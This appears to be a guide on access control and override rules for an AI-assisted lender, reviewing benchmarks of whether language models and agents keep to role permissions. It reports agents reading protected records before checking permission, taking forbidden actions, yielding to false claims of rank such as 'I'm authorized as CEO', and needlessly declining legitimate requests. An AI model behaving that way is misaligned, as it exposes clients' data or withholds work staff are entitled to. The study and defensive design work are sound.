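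Access rules can give the wrong result when the facts they use are out of date or when the people they restrict can edit those facts. If the personnel system still lists an advisor under her old branch, she keeps access to its clients and cannot open her new clients' files. If an advisor can edit the loan size, he can lower it until the file falls within his limit. The facts that decide access therefore need at least as much protection as the files themselves.

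### Rights that outlast their purpose

Roles also multiply when an administrator creates a new one for each exception. Passwork's *Access control policy*, a software vendor's guide, illustrates this with a firm that ends up with 400 roles for 250 employees, including a temporary finance role from 2023 that can still alter the general ledger. The guide gives no data on how common this is, but it can easily happen because unnecessary permissions inconvenience nobody, whereas people complain the same day when a missing one stops them working.

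Suppose an operations clerk covers for an analyst for two weeks in August, and nobody removes the analyst role afterwards. In December the clerk can still enter a document and then assess the loan that depends on it. The administrator could have prevented this by setting an end date when granting the role, so that the clerk would have needed a new request to keep it. When someone changes jobs permanently, the administrator should remove the old role in the same step as adding the new one.

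The lender must also be able to list the permissions it has granted. The 2001 standard requires a system to show which roles a user holds and which users hold a role, but not which permissions a role carries, because many widely used systems lacked that feature. A lender buying software should insist on it. Without it, a supervisor who confirms each year that four people are analysts may not know what an analyst is able to do.

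### Emergency access

No set of rules will cover every legitimate need. A client may have to change a repayment when their advisor is ill and no colleague at the branch is free. With emergency access, an advisor elsewhere could open the file at once by giving a reason, and a supervisor would review the access afterwards.

The best evidence on how people use such rights comes from medicine, where a delay can injure a patient. In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, Rostad and Edsberg (2006) examined access logs from a hospital's electronic patient records and found that staff used exceptions to the normal rules in ways "too frequent and widespread to be considered exceptions". Emergency access can therefore become an ordinary way of opening files, although evidence from one hospital cannot establish how bank staff would behave.

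Frequent use also weakens the later review. If each of the lender's 12 advisors opened one file a day this way, supervisors would have 240 cases to review in a month of 20 working days. At ten minutes each, that is 40 hours of work, and the supervisors would probably start approving cases without reading them.

Heavy use of emergency access may mean that the normal permissions are too narrow. If most of the 240 cases involve absent colleagues, the lender should give each advisor a named deputy with standing access to the same clients. It can then keep emergency access for rare cases, limit it to reading and simple servicing, and have it expire automatically at the end of the day. Nobody needs emergency access to the cut-off or the model settings to serve a client.

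### What an assistant may read

A conventional screen shows fixed fields, so the software can leave out the ones a user may not see. A language-model assistant writes new text from whole documents, and anything in them can turn up in its answer. Suppose a bakery's folder contains a supervisors-only memo about suspected fraud. If an advisor asks for a summary of the folder and the memo is part of the model's input, the summary may mention that "questions about invoices remain open". The advisor then knows of the suspicion and might tell the client.

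The lender can protect the memo more safely by having the search software check the advisor's permissions first and pass the model only the documents the advisor may open. If the lender instead told the model not to disclose the memo, secrecy would depend on the model following that instruction every time. The same restriction must also apply to the memo's content in stored summaries, search indexes and notes from earlier conversations. Otherwise a summary written for a supervisor on Monday could inform an answer to an advisor on Tuesday.

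Fazlija, Orlov and Sikdar warn in *ACCESS DENIED INC* that simple filtering by clearance level can cause performance and privacy problems. At the lender, an assistant without access to the memo might report that the bakery's file raises no concerns. But a warning that the search had left something out would reveal that a restricted document exists. The lender could put the same notice on every answer, whether or not the search left anything out, stating that the answer covers only documents the user may open.

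### An agent's rights

Firms often give an AI agent a login with wide access so that it can serve everyone. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) describes the resulting risk as a modern case of the confused deputy. In computer security, this term means a program that holds authority on behalf of many parties and uses it for someone who lacks it. The person asking may intend no harm. For example, a clerk may ask the agent to update a client's bank details without knowing that the change needs an analyst's approval, and the agent can make the change if its login permits it.

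An agent should therefore have no wider rights than the person it is acting for, and often it should have narrower ones:

agent's permissions for a request = requester's permissions ∩ permissions the task needs

The symbol ∩ means that a permission must be in both sets. If an analyst asks the agent to compare the accounts of two bakeries, the agent can read both bakeries' accounts. It cannot edit them, even if the analyst can, because the task does not require editing.

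Agents can also defeat segregation of duties. If one analyst's agent proposes a change and another analyst's agent approves it, the log shows two names although no second person has looked at the change. The lender should require the second analyst to approve the change personally, and the log should record both the agent and the person it acted for.

### Whether models keep to role rules

A firm might hope to avoid much of this work by telling the model who is asking and what that person may see, and relying on it to refuse everything else. Researchers tested several versions of this approach in 2025 and 2026.

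In *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that turn questions into database queries follow role-based access rules. Queries suit this test because a program can check exactly which tables and columns each one uses. They gave every database four roles, ranging from full access to very little, and asked the models to write a query when the role allowed it and to refuse otherwise.

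When GPT-4o-mini received the rules and made the decision in one step, it refused 71% of the forbidden requests on Spider, the simpler of two sets of databases. When one copy of the model wrote the query and a second checked it against the rules, the figure rose to 86%. On BIRD, the harder set, the checking step raised refusals of forbidden requests from 76% to 95%, but more than a fifth of all refusals there were wrong.

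The researchers also trained two small models on examples of permitted and forbidden requests. They scored each model by F1 (1 is perfect), which combines the share of its refusals that were right with the share of forbidden requests it refused. Mistral 7B scored 0.93 on Spider, the dataset it was trained on, but only 0.66 on BIRD. The two-copy GPT-4o-mini method fell from 0.90 with short policies to 0.69 with long ones, and a real firm's policies are likely to be long. Klisura and colleagues also describe OrgAccess, an earlier benchmark of invented company permissions, on which even GPT-4.1 did poorly when several rules interacted.

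Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations*, trained models on the roles of two imaginary organisations with 20 positions each. The most accurate model on each of their two datasets was right about 90% of the time, but ModernBERT Large wrongly granted 19% of unauthorised requests and Llama 3.1 8B 25%. The models rejected almost every request from a role that did not exist in the organisation. They did worse when employees with existing roles asked for something outside those roles, which is the case a firm would meet most often.

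Almheiri and colleagues also tried requests with a false claim of rank, such as "I'm authorized as CEO to ask this". Llama 3.2 3B resisted about 70% of these and other manipulations, and 87% after training on similar examples. The researchers did not test adding or changing roles after training. A lender that relied on this method might have to retrain its model after a reorganisation, whereas an administrator can edit a list of permissions in minutes.

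All of these models were small or old by late 2026, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. Stronger models break fewer rules, but they still break more on harder tasks. Fei and Yang created roles for 53 databases and counted a violation whenever a model wrote a query that the role did not permit. GPT-5 did so on 2.6% of all requests on Spider, 10.5% on BIRD and 17.8% on LiveSQLBench, which imitates the work of large companies. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the figures were 4.9%, 7.7% and 13.3%. Violations became more common as queries combined more tables. Sometimes a model applied the rules correctly in its reasoning but still wrote a forbidden query.

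A model can do much better when it only has to judge a request and has all the relevant facts. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models as guardrails, which approve or block an action before it happens. In one part, the models judged 1,215 requests under published access policies. Qwen3.5-27B was right on 99.1%, with one wrongful approval and ten wrongful denials. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B was right on 69.4% and approved 261 of the 448 forbidden requests.

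The correct answers in that part came from policy engines, ordinary programs that apply written access rules. A lender that has written its rules for such an engine can run it directly and avoid even the 0.9% of errors. A model is more useful where the rules or the evidence exist only in prose, such as a letter delegating authority to a colleague.

Jing and colleagues also found that adding a second guardrail can do more harm than good. Placing the model GPT-OSS Safeguard after Qwen3.5-27B removed the one wrongful approval but blocked 171 more legitimate requests. Counting blocked requests can also mislead. With one review format, Qwen3.5-9B gave no usable decision on about three-quarters of the cases. The system blocked them all, so the guardrail looked strict when it had failed to judge them.

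Agents face a harder problem because they have to find the relevant facts themselves. Zhao and Lin built 100 pairs of office tasks. Both tasks in a pair begin with the same request, but it is permitted in one and forbidden in the other, depending on the company's records. To pass, an agent must complete the permitted task and commit no violation in either. In one example, an agent asked to pay an invoice to a new recipient must confirm that the company has verified the recipient before it opens the confidential bank record.

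| Model | Pairs passed | Only read something forbidden | Took a forbidden action | Completed the permitted task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6.2 Astra | 59.8% | 5.7% | 2.0% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 59.3% | 34.3% | 0.0% | 91.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 27.3% | 34.0% | 1.5% | 59.0% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 12.0% | 26.0% | 35.9% | 63.1% |

The top two models have almost the same score but opposite faults. Gemini 4 Neon never took a forbidden action, but in about a third of the forbidden tasks it opened protected records before checking whether it was allowed to. GPT 6.2 Astra rarely did that, but declined or put off 32% of the legitimate requests. A test that looked only at final decisions would have missed Neon's fault, because the model refused the forbidden action after reading the record. Across all 11 model configurations tested, 78% of the violations in forbidden tasks were such premature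 readings.

The researchers selected tasks partly by how earlier models had handled them, so these scores don't predict performance on everyday office work. They also wrote 12 separate tasks that contained no protected records, and all four models they tried passed these every time.

On another 12 tasks that contained protected records, the four models' pass rates ranged from 31% to 86%. A checklist of about sixty words, which named the policy and the conditions to confirm but not the answers, raised the pass rates to between 97% and 100%. So the models could apply the rules but often missed, until too late, that a rule existed. The checklist helps only if someone already knows which checks a task requires. A firm that has worked through its own objects, actions and conditions will know this for its routine tasks.

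### Enforcing permissions outside the model

The scores vary widely, but none supports using the model as the only barrier between a user and a protected record. If the lender's staff made 200 requests a day for things they may not see, even a model with a 1% error rate would let about two through each day, and someone who wanted a particular record could keep rewording the request. A permission check in the database gives the same answer however the user phrases the question. Fei and Yang hold that enforcement should stay in the database, and Zhao and Lin conclude that authorisation by business systems "remains necessary".

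The lender's software should take the user's identity from the login, never from the conversation, where users can claim to be anyone. It looks up the user's permissions, retrieves only the documents those permissions allow, and passes them to the model. If the model then proposes an action, the software checks the permissions again before carrying it out, because a client's branch or consent may have changed since the conversation began.

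Telling the model about the rules still makes the assistant more useful. Fei and Yang point out that a database can block a forbidden query and leave the user without an answer, even when a permitted query might have answered the question. A model told that an advisor may see totals but not individual accounts can query the totals instead. If the model fails to follow the rules, the checks outside it still protect the data.

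The lender also needs to control access to the assistant's configuration. OpenAI lets organisations create custom roles for the whole organisation or for a single project. The same permissions apply on the web page and when connecting through a program, so nobody can get round a restriction by switching between them. The lender should look for these controls in any supplier's product and use them to prevent the people who use the answers from editing the prompts.

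### The access entries at the example lender

The lender's hardest choice is who may change a client's financial figures. Advisors collect the figures and are the most likely to spot a mistake, but they also gain most from a favourable estimate. The lender therefore lets advisors enter the figures, then locks the figures once the model produces a recommendation. After that, an advisor or analyst who finds an error requests a correction, and an operations clerk checks the correction against the source document before entering it. The log keeps both the old and new figures.

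None of the five roles can change the cut-off, the prompts or the model settings alone. A supervisor may propose a change, a model risk reviewer tests it, and the model's builders implement it. The reviewers can read nearly everything but cannot change the live system, because they could not independently judge a model they had adjusted themselves. They see client data without names unless they record a reason for needing the names.

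Analysts see the model's estimate immediately, except in one case in twenty, when they first enter their own. Operations staff see every figure they process, with a warning when one is blank, but no risk estimates. None of these entries grants the right to override a recommendation, which is a separate permission.

| Role | May see | May query | May change | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor | Client files, recommendations and the figures behind them | Other loan amounts and lengths; the assistant, on the same files and the product guides | Contact details; financial figures until the model gives a recommendation | Own clients and a named colleague's; emergency access ends the same day |
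| Analyst | Full files, estimates and explanations; comparable cases without names | Any input, in a copy that leaves the file unchanged | Own assessment; may request corrections to figures | Assigned cases; never a case the analyst submitted |
| Operations staff | Documents and figures for the current step; warnings about missing data | The procedure guides | Corrections that match a source document | Cases in the queue; never a correction the clerk requested |
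| Model risk reviewer | Model, settings, cut-off, prompts, logs and results for all cases | Any test, on a copy of the model | Own findings only | Names of clients only for a recorded reason |
| Supervisor | The team's cases, decisions and logs | Reports on the team; the same trial inputs as an analyst | Who handles which case; temporary cover with an end date | Own team; the other supervisor reviews any emergency access by this one |

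## Deciding who may override and who must approve

An advisor at the example lender who can see every figure behind a refusal still needs permission to lend against it. How freely the lender should grant permission to override the model depends on the kind of override. Approving one garage's loan against the model's advice risks one default, but switching off the model affects every application that day.

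### Kinds of override

| Kind of override | Example at the lender | Who has a claim to make it |
|---|---|---|
| Approving what the model refuses | Lending to a garage at 18% | The advisor, who knows the client, with an analyst, who gains less from the sale |
| Refusing what the model approves | Turning down a shop at 4% because the owner is about to retire | The advisor or analyst who learns of the risk |
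| Changing an input | Adjusting last year's turnover for a long closure | An analyst, who understands how the accounts fit together |
| Policy override for a whole class | Sending every firm from a flooded town to an analyst, whatever the model recommends | A supervisor, who answers for all the cases, after a model risk reviewer has tested the change |
| Adjustment to a portfolio | Adding two percentage points to every haulier's estimate when fuel prices jump | Analysts, who follow the sector, with the same test and approval |
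| Suspending the model | Stopping all recommendations because turnover figures are arriving blank | A model risk reviewer or supervisor, who can see that the fault affects many cases |

In the industry, a low-side override approves an application the system would refuse, and a high-side override refuses one it would approve, according to the Open Risk Manual, an online reference work. Advisors who want to make the sale have little motive to refuse, so their proposed refusals deserve to be taken seriously. Each refusal still needs a reason because, unlike with a wrong approval, no later default will reveal the mistake.

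Changing an input can distort the rest of the file. The ECB (2026), the euro area's central bank and banking supervisor, says in its guide to internal models that banks should consider how an adjusted figure relates to the others. If an analyst raises a garage's turnover to what it would have been without a closure, she must also add the wages and parts for those months, or the file will overstate the garage's profit. The lender's analysts can try such changes in a copy of the file. They then attach the result as evidence and override the recommendation openly, so that the log doesn't record a departure from the model as an acceptance.

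Individual overrides can add up to a policy override. If analysts approve 15 firms from the flooded town one at a time, each because the flood distorted last year's accounts, they have made a policy without authorization. The ECB expects banks to look for situations that systematically trigger overrides, since these may justify changing the model.

Portfolio adjustments can be expensive even when no single case looks wrong. Adding two percentage points to the hauliers' estimates turns every approval between 8% and 10% into a refusal. Suppose this affects 20 hauliers a month, with an average estimate of 9%. The lender gives up 10,000 a month if the model was right, but saves 10,000 if the hauliers' true risk is 11%. Fuel prices may fall again, so the adjustment should expire on a set date unless someone renews it.

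Suspending the model also has a drawback. The lender receives about 50 applications per working day, so each of its four analysts would have to decide 12 or 13 extra cases a day. The lender can manage that for a day or two, so it is sensible to let one person stop the model but require two to restart it.

The lender should let advisors correct AI-drafted letters without approval, because waiting for a signature would discourage them from fixing errors. But an advisor who changes "we cannot offer this loan" to "we can" has overridden a credit decision, so the limits on overriding credit decisions should apply.

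### The break-even rule

The lender's 10% cut-off is also the test for a sound override. With *G* for the profit on a repaid loan and *L* for the loss on a default, the calculation behind it gives a rule for any loan, which is to lend only if

(1 − *p*)*G* − *pL* > 0, or *p* < *G* / (*G* + *L*) = 5,000 / 50,000 = 10%.

In an override, *p* is the risk after the person deciding has considered all the evidence. Approving a loan that the model puts at 18% risk is right if the additional evidence brings the risk below 10%, but not if the risk falls only to 13%.

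The break-even point depends on the loan's terms. A guarantee that cut the loss on default to 15,000 would raise the break-even point to 5,000 / 20,000, or 25%. The lender would then gain 1,400 on average from a loan with an 18% risk of default, so the advisor could accept the model's estimate and still be right to object to the refusal. If many loans carry such guarantees, the lender should set a separate cut-off for them instead of leaving advisors to argue each case.

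### An application at 18%

Suppose the model puts a garage at 18%, mainly because its turnover fell by a third last year. The advisor knows the owner closed for four months to recover from an operation. She has also seen bank statements showing that takings have been back at their old level since the garage reopened. The application form asks only for annual turnover.

Of 100 firms with an 18% risk of default, 82 would repay and 18 would default. Suppose half of the firms that would repay could show a recovery like this, but only one in six of those that would default.

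| | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|
| All firms at 18% | 82 | 18 |
| Firms that can show the recovery | 41 | 3 |

Of the 44 firms that can show the recovery, three would default, a risk of 6.8%, so approving the garage's loan gains the lender about 1,600 on average. If the recovery is unrelated to default, the risk is still 18% and approval loses 4,000 on average.

The same calculation works for any estimate when written in odds, the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment:

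new odds = model's odds × (share of defaulters with the evidence / share of repayers with the evidence).

Here the model's odds are 0.18 / 0.82, or 0.22. Multiplying by one-third gives 0.073, which is again a risk of 6.8%.

The lender will seldom know these shares, because it may never have recorded closures in its files. But the analyst can work backwards from the cut-off to find how strong the evidence must be. The 10% cut-off means odds of 0.11, about half the garage's 0.22, so the recovery must be at least twice as common among firms that repay as among firms that default. An experienced analyst can often judge whether it is without exact figures.

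The analyst should also find out whether the model already uses this information. If it reads monthly bank data, the 18% already reflects the recovery, and the advisor is counting it twice. An operations clerk should check that the statements are genuine. Approving gains 1,600 if the evidence is good and loses 4,000 if it is worthless, so the analyst needs to be at least 71% sure that the evidence is good before she approves.

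### Limits by distance, amount and number

The further an estimate is above the cut-off, the stronger the evidence must be and the more a mistaken approval costs.

| Model's estimate | Average loss if the evidence is worthless | How many times as common the evidence must be among repayers |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 1,000 | 1.2 |
| 18% | 4,000 | 2.0 |
| 30% | 10,000 | 3.9 |
| 50% | 20,000 | 9.0 |

The lender can use the middle column to decide when a second opinion is worth paying for. Suppose an analyst's review costs 125, a quarter of proposed overrides are mistaken, and the analyst catches half of the mistakes. One review in eight then prevents a loss, so a review is worth its cost only if that loss would be more than 8 × 125, or 1,000. On a loan of ordinary size, the loss would exceed 1,000 when the estimate is above 12%.

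By the same reasoning, refusing a recommended approval should require a review when the estimate is below 8%, because a wrong refusal would then cost the lender more than 1,000. Between 8% and 12%, advisors can decide either way without review. The range should be a little wider if reviewers also block good overrides. A lender would have to replace these assumed rates with its own.

The limit by amount is needed because mistakes on larger loans cost more. With a loan three times the ordinary size, the break-even risk is still 10%, but a mistaken approval loses 1,000 on average once the estimate reaches 10.7%, so the advisor's range shrinks to between 9.3% and 10.7%. The lender should apply the limit to a client's total borrowing, because otherwise an advisor could split one large loan into three ordinary ones.

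For credit approvals in general, the ECB suggests a related measure, expected loss, which is the probability of default multiplied by the loss it would cause. Banks can delegate approvals according to expected loss and send a case to someone more senior when it passes a threshold. The garage's expected loss is 18% of 45,000, or 8,100. But a loan of the same size with a 9% probability of default has an expected loss of 4,050 even though the model recommends it, so for overrides the lender does better to use the loss from wrongly departing from the recommendation.

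Limiting how many overrides each advisor may make controls the total loss from many small ones. If each of the 12 advisors approves five loans a month within the range, and every approval loses the maximum of 1,000, the lender loses 60,000 a month. It could lose 720,000 before a year's defaults revealed the problem. If 60,000 is the most the lender will risk each month on unreviewed approvals, each advisor's sixth approval in a month should go to an analyst.

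### What each form of control costs

An advisor who needs only to give a reason to override a recommendation loses little time. At five minutes each, 60 overrides a month take five hours. The larger drawback is that nobody stops a bad override before the lender pays out the loan. This design suits low-stakes decisions and people whose past overrides have turned out well.

Requiring a second person's approval costs the lender 7,500 a month if analysts review all 60 overrides at 125 each, and it makes clients wait. Some advisors will avoid the wait by accepting a refusal they believe is wrong, or by inflating the sales forecast before entering it into the model. But requiring approval doesn't necessarily suppress good overrides. Workers on the child welfare hotline went against wrong scores more often than right ones, even where they might need a supervisor's approval.

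The reviewer also has to examine the evidence independently. An analyst who sees "approve, 6.8%" at the top of the file is likely to start from that figure, so the system should show the documents first and ask for the analyst's own estimate. The firm needs a rule for disagreements. The law firm DLA Piper notes that high-stakes decisions may require a second person's approval, escalation to senior management or a tie-breaker. At the example lender, the model's recommendation stands if the analyst rejects the override, unless the advisor takes the case to a supervisor.

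A monthly quota is cheap to run and limits the number of bad overrides, but it can block good ones. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, worked out how someone with a fixed number of overrides should use them. The best policy is to override only when the gain is at least as large as the value of saving that override for later:

threshold = value of the remaining period with *k* overrides − its value with *k* − 1.

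Suppose the garage's advisor has one override left and expects one more case this month, with an even chance that overriding would gain either 3,000 or nothing. Saving the override is worth 1,500 on average, so she should use it on the garage, where it would gain 1,600. If she expects two such cases, saving it is worth 2,250 on average, because she has a half chance of gaining 3,000 on the first and otherwise keeps an override worth 1,500 for the second. She should then turn the garage down, and because of the quota, the lender rejects a loan that would have earned it money.

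Pokharel and colleagues also proved that, in their model, multiplying all the gains by the same amount doesn't change how often the person should override. The frequency depends instead on how unequal the gains are. In a simulation with one override and two opportunities, the best policy used the override on the first opportunity about 32% of the time when gains were fairly even, and 20% when a few gains were very large. A quota is therefore hardest to manage when a few overrides matter far more than the rest. On the last day of the month, saving an override has no value, so even a small gain justifies using it.

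Pokharel and colleagues compared their model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers there had neither a scoring tool nor a formal quota, so the researchers inferred the usual placement rule from the data and counted departures from it. The odds of a departure were 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday, and 41% lower in December than in October, when the US federal financial year begins. The model predicts early use when gains are fairly even, but staffing and intake schedules could produce the same pattern, and the researchers treat it as descriptive only. The records show that the use of discretion can follow the calendar, but not how a lender's staff would respond to a quota.

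Under the strictest design, users can escalate a recommendation but not override it. This protects steps that must work the same way every time, such as identity checks, and suits staff who know the procedure but not the client. Applied to advisors, it would move all the work to the analysts. If advisors escalated 200 recommendations a month because objecting had no downside for them, reviewing each for an hour would take 50 hours of every analyst's month. Advisors whose objections were repeatedly rejected might also stop raising good ones. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people are more willing to use an algorithm when they can modify its results even slightly.

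### How recorded reasons fail

All these designs depend on a record of why someone departed from the recommendation. Most systems collect the reason as a code from a menu, free text, or both.

Codes are easy to count, but one code can cover very different reasons. "Additional client information" could mean the garage's bank statements, a signed contract or a friendly lunch with the owner. Busy staff may choose the first code on the list or the one that draws the fewest questions. A fixed menu also has no code for a fault that nobody expected, so staff would record the first ten overrides caused by blank turnover figures as "other".

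People can use free text to explain unexpected circumstances, but an entry such as "strong business, known to the branch for years" gives a reviewer nothing to check. People paste the same sentence into many files, and some write the reason after they have made up their minds. A language-model assistant can now produce a fluent justification for any decision, so good writing is even weaker evidence of good judgement.

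The lender can avoid much of this by asking for a fact instead of a justification. The form would have three boxes for the information the model lacks, the document that proves it, and the reason it changes the risk. The garage's entry would read "closed four months for surgery; statements from March to June; takings back to the earlier level". When banks override machine-learning models with many inputs, the ECB similarly expects the record to describe the information the model did not capture and explain its relevance. Someone, preferably not the person who made the override, can then add a code for counting.

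The ECB regards an accumulation of inappropriate justifications as a strong sign of a problem with a machine-learning model's design, perhaps that it is too complex. But advisors chasing a sales target could also give poor justifications, and then changing the model would not help. The lender should read a sample of the files before deciding which explanation fits.

### Capital rules on rating overrides

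The Basel framework, the international standard for bank capital, sets rules on overrides for banks that calculate their capital requirements from their own ratings of borrowers. Where a model produces the ratings, the bank must monitor cases in which people override a rating, exclude a variable or alter an input, and must identify who is responsible for approving these changes. Where ratings rest on expert judgement, the bank must state which officers may override them and how far. The framework takes effect through national or EU law.

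Article 172(3) of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation of 2013, which is in force, requires a bank to state in writing when its staff may use their own judgement to change a rating or what goes into it, and who approves such changes. The bank must also analyse how the affected loans perform. Neither text reserves the power for a particular job, so each bank has to name the people itself.

The ECB's guide explains how the ECB applies the regulation and does not add to the law. Its passages on overrides are not new, since the only listed change between the July 2025 edition and the current one, from June 2026, was to remove material on another subject. Under the guide, banks should limit how many grades an override may raise a rating and what share of ratings staff may override. They should also be stricter about upgrades than downgrades. This is prudent, because a rating that is too good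 leaves the bank with too little capital. But a lender deciding on loans also has to guard against needless refusals, which stricter treatment of upgrades does not prevent.

The ECB distinguishes overriding a rating from overruling a bank's internal policy. The lender would override the garage's rating by changing it from 18% to 6.8%, but would overrule its own lending policy if it approved the loan and left the rating at 18%. The ECB wants records of both. Recording them separately would also help the lender, because an advisor who accepts the estimate but disagrees with the cut-off is not reporting a fault in the model.

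The ECB expects anyone who overrides a machine-learning model's rating to understand in depth the factors behind the rating and to consult the available explanations first. Its definition of machine learning excludes simpler statistical methods such as logistic regression. The regulation also requires human judgement to complement statistical models, especially by considering information the models leave out. A bank under these rules could therefore bar its front-desk staff from overriding ratings, but someone in the bank must be able to do so.

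### Trading rules on exceeding limits

Algorithmic trading firms use software to decide order details such as price, timing and size. Since 3 January 2018, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) has required them to block orders automatically when the price, value or volume passes a set limit. Under Article 15(6), a firm may still submit a blocked order, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the override and a designated individual must authorise it.

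Under other articles, the firm must be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders at once, and if a strategy repeats more than a set number of times, the system must switch off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's markets authority, distinguishes soft blocks from hard ones. A soft block warns the trader that an order is approaching a limit. The trader may override it, preferably by an active step such as re-entering the order. The trader should not be able to override a hard block, even with another person's consent, without a thorough review of the limit itself that involves risk management and compliance. ESMA also warns against splitting a blocked order into smaller ones that pass.

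The example lender can use both kinds. Within the advisor's range, the advisor sees a warning and gives a reason. When the model's estimate is above 50%, nobody may approve the loan until a model risk reviewer has checked whether the estimate is faulty. Evidence nine times as common among firms that repay as among those that don't is rare, so a data error is a more likely explanation than the model having badly misjudged the client.

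### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 14*, the current text of the AI Act's provision on human oversight, requires high-risk AI systems to let the people assigned to oversee them, as appropriate and proportionate, decide not to use the system, "disregard, override or reverse" its output, and stop it. The article does not specify which employees these people should be or require that every user have the same power.

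The Act's two-person check covers only remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for instance from camera images. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. The Act's preamble, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says the two may come from different organisations and may include the person operating the system. The requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

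Article 14 does not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) sets its starting date at 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by certain other EU laws. Annex III includes assessing individuals' creditworthiness, so Article 14 could cover consumer loans, and perhaps loans to sole traders, but not loans to companies. ESMA notes that algorithmic trading is not currently on the high-risk list.

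The Act applies to a system already in use on the starting date only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A bank could therefore use an existing consumer credit model for years before Article 14 applied to it.

### The override entries at the example lender

The lender sets its override limits by the average loss from a mistaken override. An advisor alone may override when that loss is up to 1,000, and an analyst when it is up to 10,000. On an ordinary loan, this lets an advisor approve at estimates of up to 12% and an analyst at estimates of up to 30%. An operations clerk checks the documents before the lender pays out any loan, so no advisor can both approve a loan and release the money.

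Supervisors have lending targets, so they may approve an individual loan only after an analyst has recommended it. For the same reason, one supervisor proposes a change for a whole class or portfolio and the other approves it. Model risk reviewers check estimates above 50% for faults before anyone may approve the loan. They never decide a loan themselves, so they can judge the results independently.

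| Role | May do alone | May do with approval | May not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor | Override in either direction with up to 1,000 at stake, for a stated reason; correct any draft | Larger overrides, and any approval after the fifth in a month, if an analyst agrees | Change figures to alter a recommendation |
| Analyst | Decide overrides with up to 10,000 at stake | Larger overrides, if a supervisor agrees | Decide a case the analyst submitted |
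| Operations staff | Hold a file that has a visible fault | Nothing further | Override a recommendation; they escalate instead |
| Model risk reviewer | Suspend the model or the assistant | Restart it, together with a supervisor | Decide individual loans |
| Supervisor | Suspend the model or the assistant | Policy overrides and portfolio adjustments with an end date, after a reviewer's test and with the other supervisor's agreement | Approve a loan that no analyst has recommended |

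## Testing whether overrides improve decisions

Limits on overrides reduce the harm from bad ones, but the lender still needs to find out whether the overrides it allows improve its decisions. Of the 60 overrides its staff make in a month, 40 approve applicants the model would refuse, and the other 20 refuse applicants it would approve.

Suppose 8 of the 40 approved applicants eventually default. The result on those loans is

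32 × 5,000 − 8 × 45,000 = −200,000.

If staff had followed the model, the lender would have made none of these loans, so the overrides cost it 200,000. With 3 defaults instead of 8, the overrides would have earned 37 × 5,000 − 3 × 45,000 = 50,000. With 4 defaults, the lender would have broken even, since 4 in 40 is the break-even risk of 10%.

One month's result is weak evidence. Suppose each of the 40 borrowers has a true default risk of exactly 10%, so that the overrides are worth nothing on average. In about 42% of such months, three or fewer borrowers would default, making the overrides look profitable. Eight or more would default in about 4% of months.

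The lender should also compare the defaults with the model's estimates. If the model gave the 40 applicants an average default risk of 18%, about seven would be expected to default. Eight defaults would suggest that staff knew nothing useful that the model had missed, while five would suggest that staff had picked out some of the safer applicants, although the lender would still have lost 50,000.

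### The missing outcomes

The 20 refusals are harder to judge, because a refused applicant never gets the chance to repay or default.

| Refused applicants who would have defaulted | Effect of the 20 refusals |
|---|---|
| 0 | −100,000 |
| 1 | −50,000 |
| 2 | 0 |
| 4 | +100,000 |
| 6 | +200,000 |

If six of the refused applicants would have defaulted, the refusals saved enough to cancel the 200,000 loss on the approvals. If none would have, the month's overrides lost 300,000 in total. The lender's records are consistent with every row of the table. This is the missing-outcome problem, in which the decision being evaluated also determines which outcomes anyone can observe.

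The lender could estimate how a refused applicant would have done from the results of similar applicants who got loans, but those applicants may differ in the respect that led to the refusal. If an analyst refused a shop because its owner was about to retire, the similar shops that got loans probably had owners who planned to stay.

A more direct remedy is to follow the model in a random share of these cases. If the lender lends to one in four of the applicants its staff want to refuse, it makes 60 loans a year and refuses the other 180 applicants. If 2 of the 60 loans default, the 60 earn 200,000 in total, and the lender has probably forgone about 600,000 by refusing the other 180. If 12 default, the 60 loans lose 300,000 but show that the refusals saved about 900,000. The lender should exclude cases of suspected fraud and loans that the client clearly could not afford.

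### Comparing people and the model at the same approval rate

A low default rate can make a strict analyst look skilful. An analyst who approves only the half of applicants she considers safest may see few defaults even if she is poor at judging risk. A fair test compares her default rate with the model's when both approve the same number of applicants.

Suppose the model recommends approving 800 of the month's 1,000 applicants. Staff reject 20 of those and approve 40 others, for a total of 820. To match that total, the lender raises the model's cut-off slightly above 10% until the model also approves 820. If none of the 20 applicants this adds is among the 40 whom staff added, staff and the model agree on 780 approvals, and each approves 40 applicants whom the other rejects.

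| Approved only by | Applicants | Defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 40 whom the model refused | 8 |
| Model | 20 whom staff refused | Unknown |
| Model | 20 just above the old cut-off | About 2, by the model's estimates |

Staff chose better than the model only if more than six of the 20 applicants they refused would have defaulted. This comparison also separates skill from appetite for risk, because someone who ranks applicants in the same order as the model but approves more of them will have the same default rate as the model once the cut-offs match.

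### Bail judges and their risk tool

The fullest test of this kind is *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025), a study of bail judges in a large US city. The judges receive risk scores for each defendant and a recommendation to release or detain. The study's 2023 working paper, which sets out the method, covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges from October 2016 to March 2020.

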